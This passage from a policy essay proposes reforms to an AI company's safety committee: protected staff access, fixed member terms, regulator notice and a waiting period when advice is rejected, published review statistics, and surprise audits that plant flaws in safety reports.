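Staff also need a direct route to the committee. The Challenger engineers' objections never got past their managers. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed wrote to the committee. Korbak, Wang and Balesni said in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the handling of their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is one side of a dispute, and the dismissals may have been justified, but the committee can't rely on people who fear for their jobs to bring it bad news. It could meet safety staff regularly without their managers, and review any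 dismissal of someone who had recently raised a concern.

Members of OpenAI's oversight body should serve one fixed term, because the Chinese directors hoping for a second term dissented less. They shouldn't run companies that are OpenAI's customers or own shares in its suppliers. Removing a member early should require a stated reason and advance notice to the attorneys general. Otherwise, managers could get around a strong veto by replacing the members who hold it.

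If managers reject the committee's advice, they should have to tell a regulator why before the release. British nuclear operators already have to report rejected advice. For AI companies, the rule should include a short waiting period, perhaps two weeks, because the regulator would otherwise have no time to act and nobody can recall published weights.

At least once a year, companies should publish how many models the committee reviewed, approved, restricted, delayed and stopped, so that outsiders can work out the rate. They should list internal approvals separately and include models that managers withdrew after a warning. They could leave out names and technical details for a time to protect security.

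Even good statistics wouldn't show what a committee had missed, so someone should test the committee as GAO tested the ethics boards. Once or twice a year, outside experts could put a serious flaw in a realistic safety report, such as using results from a weaker version of the model or leaving out a set of failed tests. The committee would know that such tests happen but not when. The experts would reveal the flaw before any real decision depended on it and record whether the members had found it, asked for the missing data or approved the model.
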